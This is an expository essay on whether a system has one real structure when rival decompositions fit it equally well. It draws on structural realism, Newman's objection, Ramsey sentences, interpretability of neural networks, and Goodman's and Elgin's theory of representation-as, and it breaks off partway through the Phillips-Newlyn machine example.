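# Whether a system has one real structure when several interpretations fit it equally well

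## The question, and a small system that can be divided in two ways

To explain how a system works, scientists usually divide it into parts and say how the parts affect one another. Physiologists divide an animal into organs, and economists divide an economy into households, firms and banks. Many systems can be divided in more than one way, and sometimes two divisions describe and predict the system equally well. Some philosophers hold that one division is still the real one, whether or not anybody can find out which. Others conclude that a system has no structure until somebody describes it. The dispute matters for structural realism, the view that science gives knowledge of the world's structure or, in a stronger form, that structure is what fundamentally exists. It also arises in computer science, where researchers trying to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs often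 end up with several explanations of the same network.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a system has structure, that it has exactly one real structure, and that we can know which structure that is. The first means that some accounts of the system's organisation are right and others wrong, whatever anyone thinks. This leaves room for several right accounts, much as a coastline has a shape although cartographers can draw it in many projections. The second means that when two divisions conflict, at most one is correct. The third does not follow from the second. If two divisions pass every test we can devise, we cannot use those tests to tell which is real, though one of them may be.

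### Structure, decomposition and adequacy

In this debate, a structure is a non-empty set of objects together with a list of relations on those objects (Frigg and Votsis 2011, *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*). Three people of different heights, with the relation "taller than", form a structure. Three books of different prices, with the relation "more expensive than", form another. We can pair the tallest person with the most expensive book, the second tallest with the second most expensive, and the shortest with the cheapest. One person is then taller than another exactly when the first person's book is more expensive than the second's. Two structures are isomorphic when a one-to-one pairing like this preserves all the relations.

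The people and the books share an abstract structure, which *Is Structure Not Enough* identifies with the class of all structures isomorphic to a given one. A concrete structure also includes what the objects and relations are. Two structures can therefore be isomorphic even though their objects and relations differ, as height differs from price. Someone who knew only that three things stand in an order of this shape would not know whether they were people, books or suitcases.

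A decomposition is a division of a system into parts or variables, together with the relations said to hold among them. Each decomposition presents the system as having a structure whose elements are those parts. The same system can also be presented in other ways, such as a set of possible states with the relation "is followed by".

Two decompositions are equally adequate when they meet a stated standard equally well. The standard might be fit with existing data, prediction of new data, or prediction of what happens when somebody intervenes (changes the system from outside). It always has to be named, because the answer can depend on it. For example, a schematic underground map and a street map with the stations marked may show a passenger equally well which station comes next, but only the street map helps them judge how long it would take to walk between two stations.

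### Four states, two bits

A system has four possible states, W, X, Y and Z, and moves from state to state in steps. One engineer describes the states with two bits, a and b. A second engineer keeps a but replaces b with c = a XOR b ("exclusive or"), which is 0 when a and b agree and 1 when they differ. Spirtes builds a similar example from two binary variables in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. The table lists each state in both descriptions, along with the state that follows it under each of two rules.

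| State | a | b | c | Next under rule 1 | Next under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | W | W |
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | X | X |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | Z | W |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 0 | Y | X |

Since b = a XOR c, the second engineer can call c a genuine part of the system and b a mere comparison between parts, as easily as someone else can say the reverse. The philosopher David Miller made the same point with the weather, in an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness (how near a false theory comes to the truth). His basic terms are "hot", "rainy" and "windy", and he defines "minnesotan" as "hot if and only if rainy" and "arizonan" as "hot if and only if windy". Anyone who starts from "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" can define "rainy" and "windy" with formulas of the same form, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer the familiar terms.

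The choice of terms can still affect how many mistakes a forecast contains. Suppose the day is hot, rainy and windy, but a forecaster said it would be cold, rainy and windy. In the familiar terms, the forecast contains one mistake. In Miller's terms, it contains three, because the day is hot, minnesotan and arizonan, and the forecast amounts to "not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan".

Under rule 1, the four-state system keeps a the same and changes b to a XOR b. The new c is the new a XOR the new b, which is a XOR (a XOR b). The two occurrences of a cancel and leave b, which equals a XOR c. In the second description, a therefore keeps its value and c becomes a XOR c. This is the first engineer's law with c in place of b. Both engineers say that the system has a fixed bit and a second bit, and that the second bit flips at every step if the fixed bit is 1 and stays the same if it is 0.

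The two descriptions are isomorphic. Swapping Y and Z, while leaving W and X fixed, turns everything the first engineer says about the system into something the second engineer says. They are still different descriptions of this system, because the first engineer groups W and Y as the states in which the second bit is 0, while the second engineer groups W and Z that way. An observer who knew only the form of the law could not tell which grouping its author had in mind.

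Rule 2 sets a to 0 and leaves b unchanged. The new c is 0 XOR b, which is b, and this again equals a XOR c. The first engineer now has two parts that run separately, because the next a is always 0 and the next b depends only on the present b. The second engineer has a coupled system. W and Z both have c = 0, but W is followed by a state with c = 0 and Z by a state with c = 1, so predicting c also requires knowing a. No pairing of the states turns one description into the other.

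A third division uses b and c and drops a. Under rule 1 these two bits exchange values at each step, and under rule 2 b stays the same and c copies it. There are no other divisions. The University of Washington course slides *Sequential Logic Examples* put the number of ways to code four states in two bits at 24. These codes fall into three groups of eight, one for each division, because codes within a group differ only in the order of the bits and in which value of each bit is labeled 0. Under rule 2, only the division into a and b gives parts that run independently, and under rule 1 no division does.

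A system's behaviour therefore gives a reason to prefer one division only in some cases. Even under rule 2, that reason depends on the standard that parts should run independently of one another. The first engineer's division is better by this standard, but all three divisions predict every future state without error. A critic can ask why independence should show that a division is real rather than convenient.

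### What happens when somebody intervenes

A real part ought to be something one can change by itself, but the result of intervening on c alone depends on which other variable belongs in the description. Suppose the system follows rule 1 and starts in state X, and somebody changes c from 1 to 0 "and nothing else". If "nothing else" means that a stays the same, the system moves to W and remains there. If it means that b stays the same, the system moves to Z and then alternates between Z and Y. Spirtes finds no natural way to choose between the two readings, given c alone, and adds that a randomised experiment would not reveal the ambiguity.

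Which changes count as local also depends on the variables. Spirtes describes a pair of particles on a line, each of which stays where it is unless something moves it. He then redescribes them with two mixed quantities, C (twice the first position plus the second) and D (the first position plus twice the second). The same law holds for C and D, which also stay constant when left alone. But suppose the particles are at 2 and 3 and somebody moves the first to 0. This changes only one position but both mixed quantities, as C drops from 7 to 3 and D from 8 to 6. Conversely, changing C without changing D requires moving both particles.

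Most people will feel that the positions are the right variables here, and Spirtes acknowledges a reason for this. The particles occupy separate places, so to change C alone at will, a mechanism would have to coordinate what happens at both places at the same instant, which would require a signal faster than light. He doubts that this helps with most of the systems that scientists study, because inflation and gross domestic product, for example, do not occupy separate regions of space, and neither do two traits of one personality. *Green and grue causal variables* extends Spirtes's translations to linear causal models in general. According to its abstract, his result suggests that no set of causal variables is the correct one. The article then examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can narrow the choice of variables.

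### Three kinds of multiplicity

Some descriptions have the same content in different notation, so having several of them raises no problem about what is real. For example, height in inches and height in feet give a person different numbers but sort people in the same way. The eight codes that differ only in the order and labelling of two bits are also the same description in different notation.

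Other descriptions differ in their level of detail. Doctors once measured total cholesterol as a cause of heart attacks, and later research distinguished LDL cholesterol, which causes heart attacks, from HDL cholesterol, which prevents them. Nobody can work out the two amounts from the total alone. The total can mislead doctors choosing a treatment, because a drug might lower it in several ways with different effects on the heart, but it is compatible with the more detailed description. Similarly, in the four-state system, someone who records only the value of a under rule 1 has a correct but incomplete description.

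The hard cases are rival descriptions, which have the same level of detail but are incompatible about what the parts are or what they do. It is not always obvious whether two descriptions are rivals. Spirtes considers someone who replaces height and weight with their sum and difference, from which the original pair can be recovered. He leaves open whether the sum and difference are an odd way of talking about height and weight or odd properties in their own right. The same doubt applies to the two engineers. As long as each only offers a way of labelling the states, they agree about everything, and their descriptions differ as two languages do. They contradict each other once the first adds that b is a real part of the system and c is not, and the second asserts the reverse. Much of the debate is about whether anything about the system makes these added claims true or false.

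### Why a trained neural network raises the same question

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. The input might encode the pixels of a photograph, and the output might give a probability for each of several labels. In a simple network, each unit (or neuron) multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing any negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which changes with the input. During training, another program adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones, and nobody decides what any particular unit is for. The weights stay fixed after training, and anyone who has the file can read them all and calculate every activation, just as anyone can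 read every transition of the four-state system from the table. But the file does not contain a division of the network into parts with jobs. The units are one candidate, but an analyst can replace the activations of two units with their sum and difference without losing any information, as with height and weight, and the sum, rather than either unit alone, may track something recognisable in the photograph.

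Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the parts of a neural network and explain how they produce its behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that obvious components such as single neurons and weights often don't correspond to meaningful functions. Many researchers therefore look for patterns spread across many neurons. A layer's activations together specify a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Such a pattern corresponds to a direction in that space, which need not run along any one neuron's axis.

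Williams and colleagues also object to the assumption, which they find behind much of this work, that a network has "One True Decomposition" to be found. They point to biology, where one researcher treats the firing of a nerve cell as a simple activity, another explains it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and neither account is uniquely correct. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

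However, the biological comparison concerns accounts at different levels of detail, which need not conflict. It helps less with rival accounts at the same level, and networks appear to have those too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found different subsets of a network that each reproduce its behaviour, and different algorithms that each match its internal states.

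## Structural realism and the objection that structure comes too cheaply

Modern structural realism began as an answer to a problem about the history of science. Scientific realists believe in the unobservable things that successful theories describe, such as electrons and electromagnetic fields. They argue that the theories' success would otherwise be a miracle, since a theory that was badly wrong about electrons should not predict the results of so many experiments. Their critics point out that scientists have discarded many successful theories, including some about things that do not exist, and conclude that we should expect today's theories to be discarded too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic meta-induction.

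### Fresnel's equations

In 1989, the philosopher John Worrall proposed a position that accommodates both arguments. His main example comes from nineteenth-century optics. Augustin Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that supposedly filled all of space. He worked out how much of a beam a surface reflects and how much it lets through. If the light vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected beams, the amplitude of the reflected light is, apart from the sign, sin(i − r)/sin(i + r) times that of the incoming light. The beam arrives at angle i and continues on the other side at angle r, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface. A beam that strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees continues at about 28 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 0.30. Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects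 about 9 per cent of it.

In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light is an oscillation of electric and magnetic fields, not of an elastic solid. The same formula follows, with the strength of the electric field in place of the movement of the ether. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure. Henri Poincaré had reached much the same conclusion at the start of the twentieth century. He thought that equations express true relations between real objects, while words such as "motion" and "electric current" only name the images we substitute for those objects. As Frigg and Votsis reconstruct the argument, Fresnel's success is no miracle, because he had the structure right, and the loss of the ether doesn't count against structural realism, because a structural realist never had to believe in it.

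It is unclear how far the example generalises, because equations seldom survive a change of theory intact. More often, an old equation holds approximately, under special conditions, in the new theory, as Newton's law of motion does in general relativity. Worrall accepts this looser kind of survival. Michael Redhead, also a structural realist, has doubts about it, because the structure can change a great deal from one theory to the next. For example, the order in which one multiplies two quantities can affect the result in quantum mechanics but never does in classical mechanics.

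Structure can also survive a change of theory where there are no equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) gives the example of combustion, which chemists once explained as the release of a substance called phlogiston and later as a reaction with oxygen. Phlogiston does not exist, but chemists on both sides classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (heating them until they turn to powder) as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse.

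Stathis Psillos objects that more than structure survived from Fresnel's theory to Maxwell's. Fresnel relied on the conservation of energy, for instance, which Maxwell kept and Psillos counts as non-structural. Some structural realists reply that this principle is entirely structural. The disagreement is hard to settle until someone specifies what counts as structure.

### What it means to have a structure

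Worrall is usually read as an epistemic structural realist, someone who holds that science gives us knowledge only of the structure of the unobservable world. Epistemic structural realists differ over how much this lets us know. On the mildest version, we know the properties and relations of unobservable things, but not the things themselves. On a stricter version, we know only the relations. Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap went further and held that we know only the formal pattern of the relations. Frigg and Votsis illustrate the difference with the statement that mercury is denser than iron. An ordinary realist thinks we know what being denser consists in. Russell thought we know only formal facts about the relation, such as that it is transitive, so that if it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C.

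In all of these versions, an entity's structure is somewhat like a house's floor plan. The house also has walls made of some material, but we have seen only the plan.

James Ladyman and Steven French proposed a different version in 1998, called ontic structural realism. They take structure itself to be basic, with no hidden natures behind it. In the most radical form of the view, there are no individual things. It is then misleading to say that things "have" a structure, because an electron is at most a position in one, much as second place in a queue is nothing apart from the queue.

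The case for this version comes largely from quantum physics. Two electrons can have opposite spins along every direction, although neither has a definite spin of its own. They can also share the same spatial description, so that no property distinguishes them. French and Redhead argued in 1988 that either the electrons are not individuals, or something that no experiment could detect makes them two. Simon Saunders later suggested that the relation between them is enough to make them two. Each electron's spin is opposite to the other's, and nothing can have a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two electrons.

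The standard complaint against ontic structural realism is that relations need things to relate. Some ontic structural realists answer that these things may themselves be structures, whose parts are also structures, with no lowest level. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam instead concede that there are things, but deny that they have any properties beyond their relations to one another.

In *The Structure, the Whole Structure and Nothing but the Structure?*, Psillos (2004) argues that structures need objects and that philosophers of science should study structures *in re*, which exist in the things that have them. On this view, the order of height among three people exists because of the people and their heights. In the version published in 2006, Psillos also argues that ontic structural realists cannot accommodate causation.

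Psillos also argues in the 2004 paper that we need a substantive, non-structural assumption before we can talk about *the* structure of something. The four-state system shows why one might think so. Listing the states W, X, Y and Z doesn't settle whether W belongs with Y, as in the first engineer's description, or with Z, as in the second's. Both groupings exist as sets of states, so describing the system's structure requires deciding which groupings and relations to include.

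### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman worked out what happens when nobody makes that decision, in a critique of Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell held that we are directly aware only of our own perceptions, which have causes in the outside world. He assumed that different perceptions have different causes and that the relations among perceptions mirror relations among the causes, though the two sets of relations need to share only their form. Someone who hears three notes of rising pitch can infer that some relation orders the three events that caused them, but not what that relation is. Russell concluded that we can know a good deal about the structure of the physical world but nothing about its intrinsic character.

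Newman observed that such knowledge amounts to very little, since it has the form "there is some relation, R, and the things in the world have structure W with respect to R". Whether a claim like this is true depends on what counts as a relation. Logicians identify a relation with the set of ordered pairs of things it holds between, so "father of" is the set of all pairs of a father and his child. Any set of pairs counts as a relation, whether or not the pairs have anything in common.

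We can give four coins the structure that the four-state system has under rule 1, where W and X each lead to themselves and Y and Z lead to each other. We pair a penny with W, a nickel with X, a dime with Y and a quarter with Z, and define a relation that holds only from the penny to itself, the nickel to itself, the dime to the quarter and the quarter to the dime. The coins with this relation are isomorphic to the states with the relation "leads to". The only fact we used about the coins is that there are four of them. The same procedure works for any structure and any collection of the same size, and in a larger collection we can apply it to some of the members.

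Four objects form 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs, including the pairs of an object with itself. A relation can include or omit each pair, so there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, binary relations on four objects. These include every pattern that a single binary relation can form on four objects. The pattern of rule 1 occurs six times, once for each choice of the two objects that lead to each other. So someone who says that four things stand in some relation with this pattern has told us only that there are four things.

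Newman's objection leaves Russell with a dilemma. If he does not specify the relation R, his claim is true of any collection with enough members, and experiment can discover only the number of things in the world. If he does specify R, he claims to know something other than structure, so his theory of knowledge is false.

Newman considered two replies Russell might make. The first is that he meant a real relation, not a fictitious one whose only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. But by Russell's own account, that is all we know about the real relations too. The second is that he meant an important relation. Importance would then have to be one of the basic, unanalysable features of the world, which Newman thought absurd.

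Knowing what the objects are does not solve the problem either. In *Is Structure Not Enough*, Votsis adapts Newman's example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we paint a line between every two people who are acquainted, "acquainted with" and "joined by a line" hold between exactly the same people. Someone could know the whole pattern, and know that its objects are people, without being able to tell which of the two relations we meant.

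Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. He said he had in effect been assuming more than structure all along, for instance that perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes.

### Ramsey sentences

Many later structural realists state their view with the help of a device that Frank Ramsey invented. One writes a theory as a single sentence, replaces every term for something unobservable with a variable, and adds "there are" at the front. If the observational terms are O₁, …, Oₙ and the theoretical terms T₁, …, Tₘ, the theory and its Ramsey sentence look like this:

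Theory: Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ)

Ramsey sentence: ∃t₁ … ∃tₘ Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ)

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and the small letters range over properties and relations. Grover Maxwell, who brought the device into this debate, used the example "If a radium atom decays, a nearby Geiger counter clicks." This becomes "There are two properties such that, if something has both, a nearby Geiger counter clicks." The Ramsey sentence has the same observable consequences as the original theory. It still implies that the two unobservable properties exist, but it no longer identifies them. This seems to be what an epistemic structural realist needs.

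In 1985, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed that Newman's objection applies here too. In a slightly richer version of the radium theory, at least one radium atom is decaying, and whenever one decays, there is a click. The Ramsey sentence is then "There are two properties such that at least one unobservable thing has both, and whenever an unobservable thing has both, there is a click." If there is a click, we can pick any unobservable thing and let both properties be the property of being that thing. This makes the Ramsey sentence true even in a universe without radium. If there is no click, no choice of properties will make it true. The Ramsey sentence therefore implies only that there is a click and at least one unobservable thing.

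Jeffrey Ketland proved a general version in 2004. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's statements are true. According to Ketland's theorem, as Frigg and Votsis present it, a Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches the observable part of the world and contains the right number of unobservable things. They point out that, contrary to a common exaggeration, a Ramsey sentence can be false even when its claims about observable things are correct and there are enough objects, because the theory may have no single model that meets both conditions. Still, the theorem leaves the structural realist hardly any claims to defend about the unobservable world. Demopoulos and Friedman concluded that Russell's realism collapses into a form of empiricism, in which any two theories with the same observable consequences are equally true.

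### Putnam's generalisation

Hilary Putnam used similar reasoning in the late 1970s against a much broader kind of realism. His opponents believed that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false, because what the world is like doesn't depend on our theories. Putnam asked them to imagine such a theory. If it is consistent, it has a model. If the world also contains the right number of things, we can pair them one to one with the elements of the model in a way that fits all the observations. We can then interpret each word of the theory as referring to whatever the pairing assigns to it, and the theory is true on this interpretation.

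A realist will object that this reinterpretation is not what the words mean. Putnam asked what makes the intended meaning the right one. The realist might answer that "electron" refers to whatever causes certain effects in certain instruments. But "refers" and "causes" are also words, and Putnam argued that we can reinterpret them like the rest.

Newman's objection applies to people who claim to know only structure. Putnam's is more general, because it concerns what fixes the reference of any word. The law that the two engineers share under rule 1 is a small example, since it is true whether "the second bit" refers to b or to c.

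Worrall responds by dropping the requirement that each term refer to something. He suggests that a theory's mathematical structure, taken as a whole, may reflect reality without each part standing for a separate item. Frigg and Votsis find it hard to see how a whole could do this unless its parts corresponded to something at some level. Most other replies keep reference and try to limit the relations that could make a structural claim true.

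### Natural relations

David Lewis replied to Putnam that only some relations are natural, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world. The relation we invented for the four coins is an arbitrary grouping. For Lewis, which relations are natural is a contingent fact that does not depend on anybody's theory. He thinks the world itself makes some interpretations better than others, so he is not offering Putnam another sentence to reinterpret. The same restriction to natural relations would answer Newman, because a Ramsey sentence whose variables range only over natural relations can be false however many things there are.

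Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi point out that this appeal to natural relations amounts to the ordinary realist's belief in natural kinds. Scientists have changed their minds radically about which kinds are natural, so the proposal brings back the problem Worrall wanted to escape. Psillos argues that telling natural relations from unnatural ones requires non-structural knowledge, which the epistemic structural realist says we lack. Demopoulos adds that scientists can also make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Some philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen, reject natural divisions altogether.

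A structural realist could try to avoid Psillos's objection by claiming only that some natural relation has the pattern in question. This claim is not trivial, because there may be few natural relations. But true predictions support it no better than they support the trivial claim that some relation, natural or not, has the pattern. The realist needs another reason to believe that a natural relation has it, perhaps that arbitrary relations would not explain why the predictions succeed.

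### Causal and modal relations

In *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, Chakravartty (2004) looks to causation for the restriction. He identifies structure with relations among properties such as mass, charge, volume and temperature, which dispose things to behave in particular ways. A gas with a certain volume, for example, is disposed to rise in pressure when heated. Two systems have the same concrete structure only if the same kinds of properties stand in the same kinds of relations. The four coins lack the concrete structure of the four-state system because the dime never turns into the quarter.

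Newman's argument does not apply to structure in this sense, but this sense also means that we can no longer separate a thing's structure from its nature. Mass and charge belong to the nature of an electron, so anyone who knows its causal structure knows part of its nature, and the central claim of epistemic structural realism is false. David Papineau complained that restricting belief to structure in this sense is "no restriction at all". Chakravartty answers that careful realists had already limited their belief to causal structure, and that his account makes the limit explicit.

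Melia and Saatsi suggest a related restriction. A set of pairs lists the things that stand in a relation, but scientific laws also have implications for what would happen in other circumstances. Our coin relation has no such implications, since replacing the dime with a button would give us no reason to expect any change in the quarter. Melia and Saatsi would add expressions such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language of the Ramsey sentence, and Ketland's proof then no longer works. Frigg and Votsis reply that these expressions would apparently have to count as basic logical terms, and that it is unclear what would justify this.

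Ladyman and Don Ross defend ontic structural realism in a similar way. They deny that a relation is just a set of pairs, and they think the basic structure of the world is modal, meaning that it includes facts about what is possible, what is necessary and what would happen if things were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of modal structure that survived a change of theory. Newton explained that the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth because of how gravity acts on the Moon's rotation. Physicists still accept this explanation, and what it implies about other possible cases, although general relativity has replaced Newton's theory of gravity. But anyone who accepts modal structure must accept necessity in nature, which Lewis and other followers of David Hume do without. Lewis thought that everything else about the world depends on which local qualities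 occur at which points of space and time.

These proposals exclude the coin relation but do not help us choose between b and c. Under rule 1, both engineers' versions of the law imply how the system would behave from any starting state, and the result of changing c alone depends on what else stays fixed.

### Words that apply on both sides of the line

Another reply concerns which words the Ramsey sentence should replace with variables. Ketland sorts relations by the things they hold between, so he counts "larger than" as three relations, one between observable things, one between unobservable things, and one between an observable thing and an unobservable one. The Ramsey sentence keeps only the first and replaces the other two with variables. Pierre Cruse, like Melia and Saatsi, objects that this is artificial. We understand "larger than" from ordinary cases and can apply it to molecules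 without learning a new relation. Chemists likewise describe a sulphur hexafluoride molecule as an octahedron, a shape anyone can see in a crystal or a toy.

If such words stay in the Ramsey sentence, Ketland's proof fails, because the sentence then requires molecules to have the right sizes and shapes as well as to be sufficiently numerous. But Peter Ainsworth has proved a very similar theorem for the revised sentence. The revised sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that gets all the observable relations right, wherever they hold, and contains the right number of things that stand in no observable relation. The reply therefore gives us knowledge of the size and shape of molecules, but not of relations that we never observe, such as having greater isospin (a quantity that physicists attribute to subatomic particles), and these were the relations that structural realists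 set out to defend.

French and Ladyman have suggested that the trouble comes from treating theories as sentences. Many philosophers of science instead regard a theory as a family of models, each a mathematical structure. Ainsworth answers that Newman's original argument did not depend on sentences. Brading and Landry, in *Scientific Structuralism*, describe a related gap in the account of theories as models. Scientists compare a theoretical model with a data model, which is a summary of measurements and itself a mathematical structure. Two such structures can be the same in a clear sense, but it is less clear what it means for a data model to have the same structure as the measured phenomena. According to Brading and Landry, agreement between the models does not establish either the realist's claim that the world gives the phenomena their structure or the empiricist's claim that the theory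 does.

### A thin claim that may still be worth making

Votsis accepts that merely saying some relation has a given structure is uninformative, but he denies that structural realists say only that. He compares their position with counting. We know from arithmetic alone that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts two piles of 133 and 123 objects and finds 256 altogether has learned something about those objects. Similarly, set theory provides every structure of the right size, and we ascribe one of them to a physical system on the basis of observation. We begin with relations we can observe, extract their abstract structure, and infer that the relations behind them share it.

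The comparison works only if the structural claim could have turned out false. A pile can contain fewer objects than we expected, but a collection of the right size always has some relation with the structure we name. The structural claim can be false only if it says that the relations responsible for our observations have that structure. Frigg and Votsis make this explicit in their account of the reply, where causal links to our perceptions identify the relevant relations. The thin claim is therefore informative because it contains a causal description as well as a structure. It also rests on Russell's assumption that the relations among causes mirror the relations among their effects, which Newman did not dispute but others have.

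Votsis does not think we can identify the relations uniquely. He follows W. V. Quine, who argued that we can interpret the terms of one theory only by relying on another, whose terms also need interpreting. Observation and structure can rule out some unintended interpretations, but not all of them. For Votsis, structure is therefore the most we can hope to know, and a realist must accept some uncertainty about what has that structure.

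### Which relations count

Even this position assumes that the relations we start from have one definite structure. Roman Frigg has argued that a single object can have several non-isomorphic structures, and he and Votsis regard this as a problem for every kind of realist. The engineers' two descriptions under rule 2 are a simple case, since only the first has parts that run separately. Frigg and Votsis mention a possible response, taken from Ronald Giere, that there may be one true structure for each perspective on an object, and many false ones. They leave open whether this is still strong enough to count as realism.

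A realist about structure therefore has to say which relations count. Counting only causal relations may be enough to give content to the claim that a system has some structure, since this includes the transitions between the four states and excludes the arbitrary relation among the coins. The claim that a system has exactly one real structure needs a narrower restriction. In the four-state system, this restriction would have to admit b and exclude c, and under rule 1 neither causation nor natural law gives us a reason to do so.

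## Goodman: representing a thing as something

David Lewis thought that things fall into natural groups whether or not our theories match them. Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) thought that the "natural" kinds are simply the ones we habitually label. His *Languages of Art* (1968) applies this view to pictures, and philosophers of science have since built a theory of scientific models on the book. One can accept that theory without accepting Goodman's view of kinds, although he held that the arts and the sciences both help to make the worlds they describe.

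### Pictures of a man and man-pictures

Goodman rejects the theory that a picture represents whatever it looks like. *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of lecture notes on his book, lists his objections. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington and the Duke resemble each other, but the Duke does not represent the portrait. Paintings also look more like other paintings than like anything else. And a picture does not have to resemble its subject. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific Representation Is Representation-As*, mention the Holbein portrait that persuaded Henry VIII to marry Anne of Cleves. She looked so different from it that he had the marriage annulled, but it was still a portrait of her.

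Goodman concluded that a picture denotes, or stands for, its subject much as a name denotes its bearer. The word "red" likewise denotes each red thing, and the drawing next to "eagle" in a dictionary denotes each eagle. We can set up denotation by convention, with a caption, or by declaring that one thing shall stand for another. Representation-of is denotation, so a picture cannot be of something that does not exist.

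Goodman explained how there can be pictures of unicorns even though no picture stands for a unicorn. The phrase "picture of a unicorn" is ambiguous. It can mean that the picture stands for a unicorn, or it can describe the kind of picture it is, much as "desk" describes a kind of furniture. For the second meaning he wrote "unicorn-picture", with a hyphen to show that the phrase works as a single word. We can learn to sort unicorn-pictures from griffin-pictures without seeing either animal, just as we can recognise a picture as a landscape without knowing the place it shows.

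In the same way, a picture can be a man-picture without denoting any man, or denote a man without being a man-picture. A picture represents something *as* a so-and-so when it denotes that thing and is a so-and-so-picture. Goodman's example is a picture that represents the Duke of Wellington as an infant. This could mean only that the picture denotes an early part of the Duke's life, his infancy. But a cartoonist could also draw the adult Duke in a cradle, which is representation-as in Goodman's sense.

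| Picture | Whom it denotes | What kind of picture it is |
|---|---|---|
| Wellington in uniform | Wellington | Man-picture |
| An imaginary soldier | Nobody | Man-picture |
| The adult Wellington drawn in a cradle | Wellington | Infant-picture |

Goodman's full definition, given in Kortbein's *Nelson Goodman, "Reality Remade" (from Languages of Art)*, requires the same picture, or the same part of it, both to denote the thing and to be a picture of the relevant kind. Without this requirement, a double portrait of the Duke and Duchess would represent the Duke as two people, because one part of it denotes him and the whole is a two-person-picture.

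### Copying an object as it is

Goodman argued that a painter cannot simply copy an object as it is, because the same object is a man, a swarm of atoms, a complex of cells, a fiddler, a friend and more. No picture can copy all of these, and if each is a way the object is, then no single one is *the* way it is.

Goodman argued that the painter cannot choose one of these ways, such as how the object looks to a normal eye in good light, and copy it free of prejudice and interpretation. He followed the art historian Ernst Gombrich in denying that there is an "innocent eye", because what we see depends on what we have seen before and what we are looking for. Goodman argued that the laws of perspective do not provide a neutral standard either. A picture in correct perspective can send the eye the same pattern of light as the object, but only if the viewer looks through a peephole, from a fixed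 position, with one motionless eye. Many other objects, at other distances and angles, would produce the same pattern, so the light cannot determine which of them the picture represents, although it does exclude a great many others.

### Samples

Catherine Elgin, who later wrote a book with Goodman, pointed out that denotation and kind are not enough for representation-as. Suppose someone declares that a drawing of a tree stands for a philosophy department. The drawing then denotes the department and is a tree-picture, but we have learned nothing about the department, and it would be odd to say that it is represented as a tree.

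To fill the gap, Elgin used another of Goodman's ideas, exemplification, which is the relation between a sample and the properties it is a sample of. Goodman's formula for it, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), is "possession plus reference". A tailor's swatch has a certain colour and weave and also refers to them. It is also square, but it does not exemplify squareness, because which properties a sample exemplifies depends on how people use it. A sample must also have the properties it exemplifies, so only something red can be a sample of redness, although we can let anything stand for it. Frigg and Nguyen add that the sample must make the property noticeable and let us learn about it. A torch beam travels at the speed of light but does not exemplify that speed, because we cannot discover the speed by looking at the beam.

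In *Making Manifest*, Elgin (2011) describes an inspector who takes a sample of air from a mineshaft. The inspector does not know beforehand what proportions of gases the sample will exemplify. After measuring them, the inspector still has to decide whether they are typical of the whole mine or only of air at that depth. An accurate measurement of the sample can therefore mislead the inspector about the air elsewhere.

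On Elgin's account, representation-as also includes a claim about the subject. A cartoon of Margaret Thatcher as a boxer exemplifies properties such as strength and relentlessness and imputes "those properties or related ones" to her, meaning that it represents her as having them. In the tree example, the person who chose the drawing did not impute any property to the philosophy department. Ink and paper are not literally relentless, so Goodman and Elgin allow a picture to exemplify some properties metaphorically, as a painting does when we call it sad.

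### A machine that models an economy

Frigg and Nguyen agree with Elgin that the imputed properties need not be the ones the representation exemplifies, but they find the phrase "related ones" too vague, because any property is related to any other in some way. They therefore require a key, a rule for converting the model's properties into the properties that its users impute to the system. Their theory is called DEKI, after its four elements: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation.

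One of their main examples is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a system of pipes and reservoirs built to model an economy. We need an interpretation to see the machine as an economy. Amounts of water count as amounts of money, at a fixed rate of litres to millions of an imaginary currency, and water flowing through a pipe counts as money moving through part of the economy. Under this interpretation, the machine exemplifies flows of money, although it contains only water. Under another interpretation, the same pipes could model a water supply.

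The machine was an economy-representation before it represented any particular economy, just as a man-picture need not be a picture of anyone. People later used it to represent New Zealand's economy. To illustrate the four steps, suppose a litre counts as a million units of the imaginary currency and the users want to predict the effect of a tax cut.

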